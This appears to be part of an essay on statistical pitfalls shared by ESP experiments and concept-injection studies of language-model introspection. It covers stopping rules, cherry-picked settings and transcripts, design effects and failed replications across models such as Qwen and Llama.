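If the true rate is 10 percent at every setting, the chosen setting may still show a rate of 22 percent on the first group, but it will show 10 percent on average on the second. To use all the concepts, the researcher can swap the two groups, repeat the procedure and average the two results. The researcher must not change the setting after a disappointing result on the second group, because that would make the second group part of the search.

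New trials with the same concepts are not quite enough. Singh and colleagues tested each setting with 500 injection trials spread over 32 concepts, then reran the best settings with 250 trials per concept. The rerun removes the luck of individual replies, so it is better than reporting the first result. But the chosen layer and strength may happen to suit those 32 concepts, which a rerun with the same concepts would not reveal.

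Lindsey nearly ran a proper test on new concepts when he compared types of words. He used the layer that had worked best in the main experiment, set the strength to 2, and tried 250 words in five categories. Only five of these words (cameras, mirrors, peace, phones and trees) were among the original 50, though "harmony" had appeared there in the plural. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category, so the setting works for more than the words Lindsey used to find it. The combined rate over the 245 new words would be a better estimate of how often the model succeeds than the 20 percent from the search.

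The strength that works best differs from concept to concept, but choosing the best one for each concept from the same trials used to measure success inflates the success rate. If a researcher tries four strengths and counts a concept as detected when any of them works, a success rate of 10 percent per trial becomes $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34$ percent. Anyone who wants to adjust the strength for each concept needs new trials at the chosen strength.

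### The choices behind a published rate

An injection study also involves choices about the prompt, the concepts, the way of making the vectors, the judge and the model. The three studies in the table made them in different ways:

| Choice | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | nine Claude models and several variants | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | the largest available Qwen and Llama models |
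| Layer and strength | the best combination for each model | the best of 28 to 60 combinations per model | all 75 for Qwen; 32 of 72 for Llama |
| Prompt | one main prompt and a few variants | two per task, with results from one of them in the main text | Lindsey's, with altered versions as controls |
| Concepts | 50 random words | 32 words of their own | Lindsey's 50 and 771 common nouns |
| Source of the vector | activations just before the reply | activations at the word itself | activations for prompts about the concept, minus those for neutral prompts |
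| Scoring of detection | Claude Sonnet 4 | a number at the start of the reply | Claude 3 Haiku |

The strengths in these studies are not comparable. Lindsey multiplied the unscaled vector by the strength. For Llama and Qwen, Singh and colleagues first scaled every vector to a length of 1, so their strength of 4 adds a vector of length 4. They did not scale the vectors this way for Gemma, whose activations are much larger.

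Even a few choices with two options each quickly multiply the number of possible results. With 75 settings, two prompts, two kinds of vector and two judges, a researcher can calculate 600 success rates. A researcher who calculates only one can still have this problem if they chose it based on how the replies looked.

Several of the published choices depended on the results. Singh and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each task, one conversational and one a plain instruction. In the test with two possible answers, Llama produced results like Lindsey's with both versions, Gemma only with the conversational one, and Qwen with neither. The main text shows the conversational version for Gemma and the instruction for the other two models, and the appendix gives the rest.

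This makes sense for Singh and colleagues' purpose, because their test with three possible answers is most informative for models that can already tell injections from control trials. But Gemma's detection rate then comes from the better of two prompts at its best setting, so quoting it as Gemma's general ability would be a mistake. The search is also not fully documented, since the best strength they report for Gemma on this task, 2.5, is not among the four strengths they list.

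Lederman and Mahowald report every layer, which is much more informative than reporting only the best one. For Llama, though, they kept only the strengths at which detection reached 25 percent at some layer. This raises the average detection rate, because it removes the strengths at which the model detected least. They show the excluded low strengths in an appendix. They took the five strengths for Qwen from an earlier replication by Neev Parikh, and their count of 75 settings does not include any search that produced those values.

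Researchers can also select which concepts to test. Zou and colleagues used concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. This is a sensible way to study how detection works, but the resulting accuracy applies to easily detected concepts.

Running more trials does not protect against a lucky choice of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald found a gap of 51 percentage points between Qwen's claims about itself and its claims about another model. With up to 821 replies on each side, random variation could not have produced a gap that large, but it came largely from the difference between the two prompts.

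Sceptics can select their evidence in the same way. Llama's yes-rate of 11.2 percent on the question about snakes' eyelids would look like a clear yes-bias if someone left out the many other questions with rates close to zero.

Pooley uses *specification-curve analysis* to show how much freedom researchers have in analysing a ganzfeld experiment. The researcher lists all the reasonable ways to analyse the data, carries out every one, and plots the results in order of size. In an injection study, such a plot could show the detection rate for every combination of prompt, vector and judge. If nearly all the rates were well above their controls, the choice of combination would matter little. If only a few were, the researcher would have to explain why those few combinations deserve more trust, and test them again on new data.

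### Trials that share a concept

The 28 studies in Honorton's analysis came from only ten laboratories, and two of these, including Honorton's own, carried out half the studies. If studies from one laboratory reflect the same skills or mistakes, they provide less evidence than an equal number from separate laboratories. Honorton therefore also calculated one combined score per laboratory. Six of the ten laboratories had significant results, and the total was 6.16 standard deviations above chance. Without the two most productive laboratories, it was still 3.67.

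In injection experiments, trials with the same concept form a similar group. Lindsey notes that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts even at strengths that worked for others. If "bread" succeeds on one trial, it is more likely than the average concept to succeed on the next, so the researcher learns less from a second "bread" trial than from a trial with a new concept.

Let $k$ be the number of trials per concept and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two trials with the same concept. If all concepts are equally easy, $r$ is 0. If every concept either always succeeds or always fails, $r$ is 1. The *design effect* is

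$$D = 1 + (k-1)\,r.$$

Dividing the number of trials by $D$ gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For 10 concepts with 50 trials each and a correlation of 0.4,

$$D = 1 + 49 \times 0.4 = 20.6, \qquad \frac{500}{20.6} \approx 24.$$

If the measured success rate is 20 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, not the 1.8 that the usual formula gives for 500 trials. More trials with the same ten concepts would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed $10/0.4 = 25$. Using 500 different concepts once each would avoid this loss of precision.

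The correction matters when a researcher wants to draw a conclusion about concepts in general, but a claim about only these ten concepts can use all 500 trials as its sample size.

In their reruns, Singh and colleagues used 250 trials for each of 32 concepts, or 8,000 in total, and they report large differences between concepts. If trials of the same concept had a correlation of 0.4, the 8,000 trials would give about as much information as 80 independent ones. They calculated their standard deviations across concepts, so their results reflect this variation.

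Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment is much stronger in this respect, because each of the 821 concepts appears only once at any combination of layer and strength. Their plain yes-or-no questions are more vulnerable, because each had 750 injection trials but only ten concepts. Three concepts that nearly always led to a yes could have accounted for all of Qwen's 22.7 percent on the question about fruits. A breakdown by concept would show whether this happened.

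A simple way to analyse such data is to calculate a success rate for each concept and treat those rates as the observations. Ten concepts then give ten observations, and their spread shows how uncertain the average is. For more complicated designs, a computer can repeatedly draw whole concepts at random, with replacement, recalculate the result for each draw, and use the spread of these results as the margin of error.

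An experiment that uses the same prompt in every trial has a sample of one prompt, so adding trials can't show how much the result would vary with the wording. In the experiment where Opus models named an injected word after reading a sentence, Lindsey found informally that removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made them do much worse. He therefore presents the result as proof that the ability exists, and makes no claim about how general it is. To estimate how often a model succeeds under ordinary variations in wording, a researcher would need to write perhaps 20 prompts before seeing any results, use them all, and report how much the success rate varies among them.

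## Stopping rules, dropped trials and star performers

Even a researcher who keeps to one setting and one way of scoring has to decide when to stop testing, which trials to count and whose results to show. The results so far can influence each of these decisions, as they sometimes did in Rhine's work with his best card-guessers.

### Rhine's best subjects

Psi Encyclopedia's figure of 404 hits in 1,500 trials for Linzmayer combines two series. Rhine (1934), in *Extra-Sensory Perception*, reports 238 hits in 600 regular trials, or 9.9 per 25 cards. He kept these separate from a "low-score" series of 900 trials, in which Linzmayer made 166 hits, or 4.6 per 25. Rhine began the low-score series when Linzmayer was eager to leave and had just scored 4 out of 20, to see whether a bad mood would lower the scores. When one batch of 100 trials produced 27 hits, he thought he "should have stopped then"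 and waited for a gloomier mood.

Keeping trials apart is legitimate if the experimenter decides to do so before seeing the scores. Rhine added another 750 low-score trials in 1932, with notes such as "Had lost confidence". If poor scores helped him decide which sessions belonged in this series, the regular record lost some of its worst sessions. Adding the low-score trials back changes the picture of Linzmayer's decline:

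| Period | Regular trials, hits per 25 | With low-score trials, hits per 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1931 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| October 1931 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| March 1932 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| March 1933 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The steep fall after the first period almost disappears. Linzmayer's success does not, since his combined score is still 8.7 standard deviations above chance.

Pearce kept up high scores for longer. Rhine lists 17,250 trials, including some in which Pearce had taken a sedative and some in which he was trying to score low. Pearce got 5,416 hits in total, 37 standard deviations above the 3,450 expected by chance. No stopping rule could produce such a total by luck. If ESP didn't cause it, then a leak, cheating or false records must have.

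The way Rhine divided up the trials exaggerated the drop in Pearce's scores after a visitor arrived. Rhine reports that Pearce averaged 9.6 hits per 25 before the visitor, 5.5 during a "lapse" afterwards and 10.1 once he had recovered. But Rhine ended each lapse where the scores turned upwards, so the low runs were bound to fall in the lapse and the high ones in the recovery. All the trials after a visitor's arrival average 8.0, which is a drop of 1.6 hits rather than 4.1.

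In a later test, Pearce sat in the library while Rhine's assistant Pratt handled the cards in another building. The first 12 runs of 25 cards gave 3, 8, 5, 9, 10, 12, 11, 12, 11, 13, 13 and 12 hits. Rhine reports both the average of 9.9 and an average of 11.4 that leaves out the first three runs, which he calls an "adjustment phase". He could have learned only from the scores that the adjustment took three runs.

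The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel later argued that Pearce could have left the library and watched Pratt's cards through a window, as Martin Gardner explained in a 1966 review in The New York Review of Books. A reader replied in the same magazine that Hansel's floor plan was not to scale and misplaced the windows, and that an accurate plan would show that the peeking was impossible.

### One remarkable run

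Pearce once named 25 cards in a row. Rhine writes that he held the cards himself, "playfully dared" Pearce and bet with him. According to Gardner, Rhine kept offering $100 for each correct card, nobody else was present, and the two men agreed to stop after the 25th hit. Rhine put the odds against chance at about 298 quadrillion ($5^{25}$) to 1.

Luck would not plausibly explain this run even if it had been picked from millions. But the odds are evidence only against luck, and an informal bet with no other witness gives little protection against a leak or a trick.

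For shorter runs, the number of trials searched matters a great deal. Five hits in a row have a probability of 1 in 3,125 if someone names the five trials in advance. If each of $n$ trials is a hit with probability $p$, the expected number of runs of at least $r$ hits is approximately

$$n(1-p)\,p^r.$$

Over 17,250 trials, a person guessing at random would produce an average of 4.4 runs of five or more hits. Anyone who reported only the best run, and gave its odds as 3,125 to 1, would be describing something almost certain to happen somewhere in the series.

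A run of hits may also add little to what the average already shows. Rhine put the chance of Linzmayer's nine straight hits at about one in 2 million. But Linzmayer was right on 40 percent of his regular trials, whatever the reason, and a run of nine somewhere in 600 trials is nearly 400 times as likely at that rate as at the 20 percent expected by chance.

### Deciding when to stop

The performer B.D., whom Diaconis watched at Harvard, had no fixed rule for when a trial was over. In one trial, two onlookers named the ace of spades and the three of hearts, and the audience turned up cards from two decks in pairs. If both threes of hearts had appeared together, the trial could have ended as a success. They did not, so B.D. went on to call out "Fourteen". In another demonstration, he ignored the first number an onlooker named and asked someone else for a second, and that number worked.

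*Optional stopping* means ending an experiment because of the results so far. Suppose a researcher plans up to 500 trials, checks the data after every 100, and stops as soon as a test is significant at the 5 percent level. If the model is only guessing, each check has a 5 percent probability of a false alarm, but the probability of at least one false alarm across the five checks is about 14 percent.

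| Equally spaced checks | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false-alarm rate for five checks is lower than the 23 percent for five independent tests because each check includes all the earlier trials, so the results tend to agree. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

The second row of the table applies to a researcher who runs 50 trials, gets a p-value of 0.08 and decides to run 50 more. Fixing the number of trials in advance avoids the inflated false positive rate. So does using a stricter significance threshold at each check, about 1.6 percent if there are five checks.

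The same data can have different p-values depending on the researcher's stopping rule. Suppose a model answers 12 two-choice questions, gets 9 right, and makes its third mistake on the last one. If the researcher planned to ask 12 questions, the probability of getting at least 9 right by guessing is 7.3 percent. If the researcher planned to stop at the third mistake, the probability of lasting at least 12 questions by guessing is 3.3 percent.

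Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* discusses the dependence of p-values on the stopping rule as an objection to significance tests. It quotes the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who hold that verdicts of significance "carry no inductive meaning at all". Even if that view is wrong, a p-value can't be interpreted unless the researcher also reports the stopping rule.

### Soal's second look at old records

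By 1939, the British mathematician S. G. Soal had tested over 160 people in more than 128,000 card-guessing trials and found no sign of ESP, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary. His colleague Whately Carington then suggested checking whether anyone's guesses matched a neighbouring card instead of the intended one.

A search like this will nearly always find a seemingly significant result. With about 800 guesses per person and four neighbouring positions (one or two cards ahead or behind), Soal had about 640 comparisons to make. If everyone was only guessing, the best comparison would typically show about 195 hits, against the 160 expected by chance. Taken alone, that result would have a p-value of about 0.001.

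Diaconis nevertheless considers the reanalysis acceptable, because Soal stated the new hypothesis clearly and then collected new data. In the new experiments, the photographer Basil Shackleton again seemed to name upcoming cards.

The real problem was Soal's new data. In 1960, Hansel reported that Shackleton's hits clustered on certain lines of the score sheets. One of Soal's assistants said she had seen him altering figures, and Soal said he had lost the original sheets on a train. In 1978, Betty Markwick showed that Soal had reused sequences of target digits from earlier sessions, sometimes with extra digits inserted. The Skeptic's *S.G. Soal* explains that these extra digits were nearly always hits, and *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports that the scores fall to chance without them.

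A later paper, *Soal's Target Digits*, reports statistical links between 30 of the published target series and the logarithm tables that Soal had named as their source. This supports part of his account but does not explain why the inserted digits matched Shackleton's guesses so often. *Samuel George Soal*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, treats the case as the field's most serious fraud.

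Old transcripts from injection experiments are just as easy to search. A researcher might notice that a model tends to name concepts that sound like the injected one. That would be a good reason to run a new experiment, but the transcripts that suggested the idea can't confirm it. Before the new experiment, the researcher can publish the random seed that determines the targets, and afterwards publish every transcript, to guard against suspicions like those about Soal.

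### Showcase transcripts

Lindsey calls the first set of transcripts in his results section "intentionally cherry-picked". He chose the injection strengths, and the prompt pairs used to make the vectors, because they worked well. He ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, so he did not choose among several replies. He adds that such examples were not especially hard to find, and then reports success rates for randomly selected words.

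A transcript of this kind proves that the behaviour occurs. One example would refute the claim that Opus 4.1 never reports an injection before mentioning the injected concept.

A single example can't show how often the behaviour occurs. At temperature 0, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51 percent and one that gives it 99 percent both answer yes every time. The example also can't show why the model gave that answer, because an active vector or a bias toward yes could produce the same words. In some of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 also claimed to have an emotional reaction to the injection, and he notes that he did not design his experiment to test such claims.

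With enough trials, luck alone will produce a convincing transcript. Suppose a model can't detect injections but claims to detect one on 1 percent of trials, and then names one of 50 concepts at random. It will appear to detect an injection and name the right concept once in 5,000 trials on average. In an experiment with 61,575 injection trials, the number that Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen, this would happen about 12 times.

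Showing ten injection trials picked at random by a program would give readers a fairer impression than showing hand-picked ones. For Opus 4.1 at its best setting, about two of the ten would be successes. Lindsey comes close to this by also printing failures, including denials and garbled replies.

### Incoherent answers

Leaving out the incoherent replies that strong injections often produce can change a detection rate enormously. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 injection trials at each of two layers:

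| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies | 100 | 900 |
| Detections | 50 | 270 |
| Detections as a share of coherent replies | 50% | 30% |
| Detections as a share of all trials | 5% | 27% |

Layer A looks better if the researcher counts only coherent replies, and much worse if they count every trial. The right denominator depends on the question. The researcher should divide by all 1,000 trials to find out how often an injection leads to a usable report, and by the 100 coherent replies to find out how often the model claims detection when it can still answer.

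The second question is harder to answer because the injection itself determines which replies are coherent. The 100 coherent replies at layer A may come mainly from concepts whose vectors disturb the model very little, and the model might have detected the other concepts more or less often. If it had answered coherently on all 1,000 trials, it could have detected anywhere from 50 to 950 injections. The 50 percent detection rate therefore applies to the coherent replies, not to injections in general.

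Lindsey counted garbled replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald excluded garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies from the total, reasoning that they provide no evidence about introspection. They kept replies in which the model denied having thoughts at all. Keeping those replies lowers the detection rate.

Some of the removed replies may have been failures, though. The judge's definition of hallucination includes "non-sequiturs", which could cover a reply that drifts into talking about dust without claiming to detect anything. The judge was also given the injected concept when it assessed coherence, so blind scoring matters here too.

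The choice matters most where coherence is low. Qwen's coherence drops sharply between layers 65 and 75, and its highest identification rate is at layer 70, so that rate would be lower as a share of all trials. Its highest detection rate, at layer 30, should change much less, because Qwen stays largely coherent at early layers except at the highest strength. Lederman and Mahowald plot coherence for every layer and strength, so readers can estimate the difference.

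They excluded the injection strengths at which Llama rarely claimed detection. This is reasonable for studying how detection works, which requires some detections, but not for estimating how often Llama detects injections across the whole range of strengths.

### Star models and retests

Rhine found Linzmayer by testing groups of people and following up the highest scorer. Anyone chosen this way will tend to do worse on a retest, because the best score in a group usually owes something to luck, and the luck does not carry over. This is called *regression to the mean*. If the true success rates and the luck both follow bell curves, the expected score on a retest is

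$$m + r\,(x - m), \qquad r = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{luck}}},$$

where $x$ is the first score, $m$ is the group average, $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the true rates and $V_{\text{luck}}$ is the variance due to luck.

Suppose the true success rates of a group of models average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 50 trials per model, chance alone gives measured scores a standard deviation of about 4.2 points around each model's true rate, so $r$ is one third. We should then expect a model that scored 22 percent to score only 14 percent on the retest. With 1,000 trials per model, $r$ is 0.91 and the expected retest score is 21 percent.

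Gardner wrote that star subjects "invariably and inexplicably lose their former powers". Regression to the mean explains part of this pattern, but it can't explain Linzmayer's fall from 9.9 to 6.5 hits per 25. Over 600 trials, the standard deviation from luck is only 0.4 hits per 25. The low-score trials that Rhine set apart account for most of that fall. Pearce's fall was also too large to be luck. He averaged 9.4 in his main series and 6.0 in 5,400 later trials with another experimenter, C. E. Stuart. Rhine suggested tiredness and the elaborate test conditions as causes, but scores would also have fallen if those conditions had closed a leak.

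A report that named only Qwen 1.7B and Llama 3B would make the evidence for introspection look strong, even though the scores in *Introspection or entropy?* ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative. Averaging across language models can instead hide a real effect in one of them. If one of 14 models had a genuine score of 4 and the others averaged zero, the overall mean would be only 0.29.

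The remedy is to test the interesting model again, with the number of trials and the rule for dropping replies fixed beforehand. The researcher should base the number of trials on the lower score that regression to the mean predicts, not the one that attracted attention. Suppose the model's true success rate is 12 percent and its false-positive rate is 3 percent. With 50 injection trials and 50 control trials, the difference would be significant at the 5 percent level only about 40 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent with 200 of each.

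The retest needs new concepts, as a test of a chosen setting does, and new control questions. Qwen 1.7B's high score could come from something peculiar about the factual questions used as controls, in which case reusing them would produce a high score again.

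## Replication in other models and laboratories

A researcher who retests a model with new concepts can check whether the first result was due to chance, but still uses the same equipment and prompts and may repeat the same unnoticed mistakes. ESP researchers argued for decades about what else had to change for a repeated experiment to count as a replication, and similar disputes have begun over language models.

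### The joint communiqué and the automated ganzfeld

Hyman and Honorton ended their debate about the early ganzfeld studies without agreeing about ESP. In their joint communiqué of 1986, they left the question to future experiments by a wider range of investigators and set standards for those experiments. They asked experimenters to guard against leaks, test and document how they randomise the targets, correct for multiple analyses, and say in advance whether a study is a pilot or a confirmatory test. They also asked that reports describe the whole procedure and separate planned analyses from later ones.

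Honorton's laboratory in Princeton had been running an automated version of the experiment since 1983. A computer picked the target from 160 pictures and video clips, showed it to the sender, presented the four choices to the receiver and recorded the ratings. Bem and Honorton reported 106 hits in 329 sessions, or 32 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The hit rate was 37 percent for video clips and 27 percent for still pictures. They analysed one further study separately because all its sessions used the same four clips, so the score could have been raised if receivers happened to prefer the clip that was most often the target.

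Hyman accepted that these studies met most of the standards. But he found that receivers beat chance only when a target had been used before, and scored at chance when it appeared for the first time. Nobody had predicted this, and Hyman thought it might indicate a flaw in the procedure. Bem replied with new analyses meant to show that the randomisation had worked. The experiments all came from one laboratory, so other laboratories had to repeat them.

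### Two meta-analyses, two answers

Milton and Wiseman (1999) combined 30 ganzfeld studies from seven laboratories, all begun after the communiqué. The hit rate over 1,198 sessions was about 27 percent, and the combined result was not significant (p = 0.24).

The average study in this collection had only 40 sessions. If the true hit rate were 33 percent, a study of that size would reach significance less than a quarter of the time, so most of the individual failures are weak evidence against that rate. The combined result is harder to explain by small sample size, because a true rate of 33 percent over 1,198 sessions should have produced a score more than six standard deviations above chance.

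Bem, Palmer and Broughton (2001) replied for the advocates in *Updating the Ganzfeld Database*. They added ten newer studies, which raised the hit rate to 30 percent and made the combined result statistically significant. They also argued that some experimenters had departed too far from the standard procedure, such as by using music as the target. Three raters who did not know the results scored how closely each study had followed that procedure. The hit rate was 31 percent in the standard studies and 24 percent in the non-standard ones.

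Keeping the raters blind was a good precaution, but it protected only the ratings from bias. Bem and his co-authors settled on standardness as the explanation after Milton and Wiseman had published a null result. That explanation may be right, but it needed new studies to test it.

Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio (2010) then combined 29 ganzfeld studies from 1997 to 2008, in *Meta-Analysis of Free-Response Studies, 1992–2008*. They found 483 hits in 1,498 sessions, or 32 percent, with a p-value of about two in 100 million. Hyman objected that combining old studies cannot show that an effect is replicable, because replicability means that an experimenter can predict a result and then obtain it. Storm and his colleagues defended their method and conclusion.

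Both reviews were competent by the standards of their time, but they reached opposite conclusions, partly because they covered different years. Pooley's comparison of the ganzfeld meta-analyses shows that decisions about which studies to include influence the outcome. Reviewers usually make those decisions when the results are already known.

### Bem's experiments and the Transparent Psi Project

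In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants, and eight gave statistically significant results. In the first, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and chose the one they thought hid a picture. The computer picked the picture's position only after the choice, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. Students chose correctly on 53.1 percent of the trials with erotic pictures and 49.8 percent of the others. Bem had changed the mix of pictures after the first 40 students.

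In the last two experiments, participants saw a list of words, typed all the ones they could remember, and then practised a random half of the list. They had remembered slightly more of the words they later practised than of the other half.

Other researchers repeated the word experiments because they were easy to run. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) describes attempts to repeat the last one at three universities. Each attempt had 50 participants, as many as Bem had used, and found no effect. *Correcting the Past* (Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues, 2012) describes seven more attempts, with 3,289 participants in total, which also failed.

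Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2015) answered with a meta-analysis of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. The overall effect was small but highly significant. They divided the tasks into those that call for fast, intuitive responses and those that call for slow, deliberate ones, and found an effect only for the fast tasks. The word experiments counted as slow, which would explain why they had failed. Like the argument about standard ganzfeld procedure, this distinction came after the failures. (Statisticians have also reanalysed Bem's data with Bayesian methods, which take the prior odds of precognition into account.)

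Kekecs and colleagues (2023) designed the Transparent Psi Project to rule out such an answer, and they describe it in *Raising the Value of Research Studies in Psychological Science*. They chose Bem's first experiment, which belongs to the fast group, and a panel of believers and sceptics agreed on the design before anyone collected data. Ten laboratories took part. Software sent each result straight to a public repository, experimenters recorded trial sessions on video, and outside auditors monitored the work.

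Participants were right on 49.89 percent of about 37,800 trials with erotic pictures, roughly 24 times as many trials as in Bem's experiment. The 95 percent interval runs from about 49.4 to 50.4 percent. Bem's 53.1 percent is well outside that interval, and even an effect a fifth as large would be outside it. The project did not test the ganzfeld, which is a different experiment, but both sides had accepted its test of Bem's design as fair before they knew the result.

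### Three ways to repeat an experiment on a model

When researchers say that an introspection result "replicates", they may mean any of three things:

- *Resampling the same model.* They run the same prompt and injections again and collect new replies. This shows whether the first result was luck.
- *Repeating the protocol on another model.* They keep the prompt, the way of making vectors and the scoring, and change the model. This shows whether the result depends on one model's training and guessing habits.
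- *Testing the claim by another design.* They keep the claim and change the test, for example by asking where an injection occurred instead of whether there was one. This shows whether the result depends on a flaw in the original method.

Resampling the same model is by far the easiest form of replication. A program can collect 10,000 replies overnight, while Honorton's laboratory needed six years for a few hundred ganzfeld sessions. The resulting p-value may be very small, but the replies all come from one set of parameters, so they are like 10,000 card guesses from Pearce alone. Such guesses can establish that Pearce scored above chance, but they cannot show that anyone else would or rule out that he saw the cards.

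A new design has to be able to fail for reasons the old one could not. Singh and colleagues added manipulated prompts to the injection test for this purpose, and concluded that models that seem to detect injections may only be detecting that something is odd. Collecting a thousand more replies to the original prompt would not have revealed this possibility, because that prompt was not manipulated.

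### One document, three models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide the clearest example of a result that is stable in one model but changes in another. In their tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they injected a vector and removed it before asking the model about it. Giving the model a document on how a language model could access its own earlier states raised the probability of a yes from 0.3 to 39.9 percent on injection trials, but only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent on control trials.

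These figures are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent because they are probabilities read from the logits, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. No judge checked whether the model also named the concept. Since 39.9 percent is less than half, "no" would still be the more common answer.

They then ran the same prompts on two larger models, with three versions of each vector. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of a yes on injection trials and the probability of a no on control trials, so chance is 50 percent.

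| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document improved the performance of both Qwen models but ruined Llama's. Part of the reason is that it says language models can introspect and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper, which reports that some models notice injected concepts. This apparently acted as a strong suggestion in Llama, whose false-positive rate rose to 97 percent.

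An accuracy below 50 percent also means that the injection had an effect, but in the wrong direction. If $H$ is the yes-rate on injection trials and $F$ is the false-positive rate, accuracy is $\tfrac12(H + 1 - F)$. With an accuracy of 37.9 percent and $F$ at 97 percent, $H$ must be about 73 percent, so the injection lowered Llama's yes-rate by 24 points. One would expect this if disturbance makes a model less confident in the answer it would otherwise give.

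The result without the document doesn't fit that explanation. An accuracy of 75.2 percent in that condition means that the injection raised the yes-rate by about 50 points, so the rate must have started below 50 percent and ended above it. A loss of confidence alone would not move the average past 50 percent. Whether the same model's answers about the same injections are evidence for detection or for general uncertainty therefore depends on the prompt.

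Something similar happens within Qwen 32B. When the document was a poetic text about attention, the model answered yes 47 percent of the time without an injection and less often with one. When the prompt described the injection accurately, accuracy ranged from 42 to 70 percent, depending on the document. The most accurate combination, at 84 percent, paired meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a model could answer that question from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing.

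They also tried a false description of the experiment, in which the researcher claims to have retrained the model's weights. Qwen 32B did about as well as with the true description, and Qwen 72B reached its highest accuracy, 96.6 percent, with the false one. A "yes" in these tests therefore means at most that the model detects some kind of intervention, not that it detects a change to its activations in particular.

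### Why more samples would not help

The three models also show what thousands of samples can and cannot do. Suppose that a researcher wants to know how much an injection raises the yes-rate in models of this general type. With $M$ models and $n$ trials on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{models}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{trials}}}{M n},$$

where $V_{\text{models}}$ is the variance of the true effect from model to model and $V_{\text{trials}}$ is the variance from trial to trial. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. With a single model, the first term stays as large as ever, and the researcher can't even estimate it.

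The researchers read the probabilities directly, which is equivalent to taking infinitely many samples for every prompt and vector, so the second term is close to zero apart from variation among the vectors. With the document, injection changed the yes-rate by +39 points in Qwen 32B, +77 in Qwen 72B and −24 in Llama. The average is +31, but a 95 percent interval based on three models runs from about −97 to +158, which includes almost every possible change. Testing ten more models would narrow the interval far more than taking ten million more samples from these three.

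Replication in other models matters less for a claim about one model. If the question is whether Qwen 32B can detect injections under this prompt, other models are irrelevant, and the researcher needs more concepts and control questions. Results varied widely across the nine concepts. In one condition, the model picked "programming" from the list in 99.7 percent of the trials where it was injected, but picked "bread" in only 0.2 percent of the trials where that was injected. However, the model picked "programming" in 43 percent of all trials, so much of that success came from a tendency to choose that word regardless of the injection. Accuracy for "death" was 6 percent in this condition and 89 percent in another.

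Other findings also failed to replicate in other models. In Qwen 32B, the prompts that improved detection tended to improve identification too (correlation 0.68, p = 0.007), but neither of the larger models showed a significant correlation. A study of Qwen 32B alone could reasonably have concluded that the two abilities are linked.

### A null result in Llama 405B

Merrill tried to repeat Lindsey's experiment on the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, and gave the outcome in the title of a 2026 post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*. The model never met Lindsey's criteria in 400 injection trials, and it made no false claim in 80 control trials. Yet Lederman and Mahowald had found detection in the same model, on up to 31.7 percent of trials at the best layer. The two experiments differ in almost every setting:

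| | Lederman and Mahowald | Merrill |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 | 2 ("love" and text in capital letters) |
| Layers | 8, from 20 to 90 | 84, with further runs at 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strengths | 7 to 10 | 5 to 18 |
| A success is | a claim of detection, with naming counted separately | detection, naming, the right order and coherent text together |
| Judge | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

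The choice of layer is probably the most important difference. Merrill injected at layer 84 of 126 because Lindsey's best results had come about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. In Llama, Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, a quarter of the way through, while at layer 80 the model named the right concept only 0.7 percent of the time. At that rate, 400 independent trials would include fewer than three successes on average, and none about 6 percent of the time. The other layers Merrill tried were all in the same part of the network.

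The 400 trials were also far from independent. They tested two concepts at five strengths with two prompts, and repeated each combination 20 times. If Llama could report a third of all concepts and none of the others, there would be a 44 percent chance that it could report neither of two randomly chosen concepts, however often each was tested. Neither concept used in these trials is among the 50 words in Lindsey's main experiment.

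Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining discrepancy. In Merrill's tests, Llama wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept until the injection strength reached about 11 for the capital letters, or a lower value for "love". Above that strength, it named the concept in text that made no sense. If a reply had reported an unexpected thought and then guessed "apple", Lederman and Mahowald would have counted it as a detection, while Merrill would have counted it as a failure. Merrill's null result is therefore compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that models can detect an injection without identifying it.

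Merrill lists further reasons the result might be wrong. To afford the computing time, Merrill stored the model's parameters in a compressed 8-bit format, which may have changed how the model responds to an injection. The software that added the vectors probably also differed from Anthropic's.

A positive control would have settled most of these doubts. The control would be to run the compressed model at a setting where others have already found detection, such as layer 30 with Lederman and Mahowald's vectors. If the model claimed detection there, then neither compression nor the software could explain the failure at layer 84. If it didn't, the compression or the software would probably be at fault, and the 400 trials would provide little evidence about Llama. Pooley recommends a related precaution for ESP experiments, which is to have an independent programmer check the study's software.

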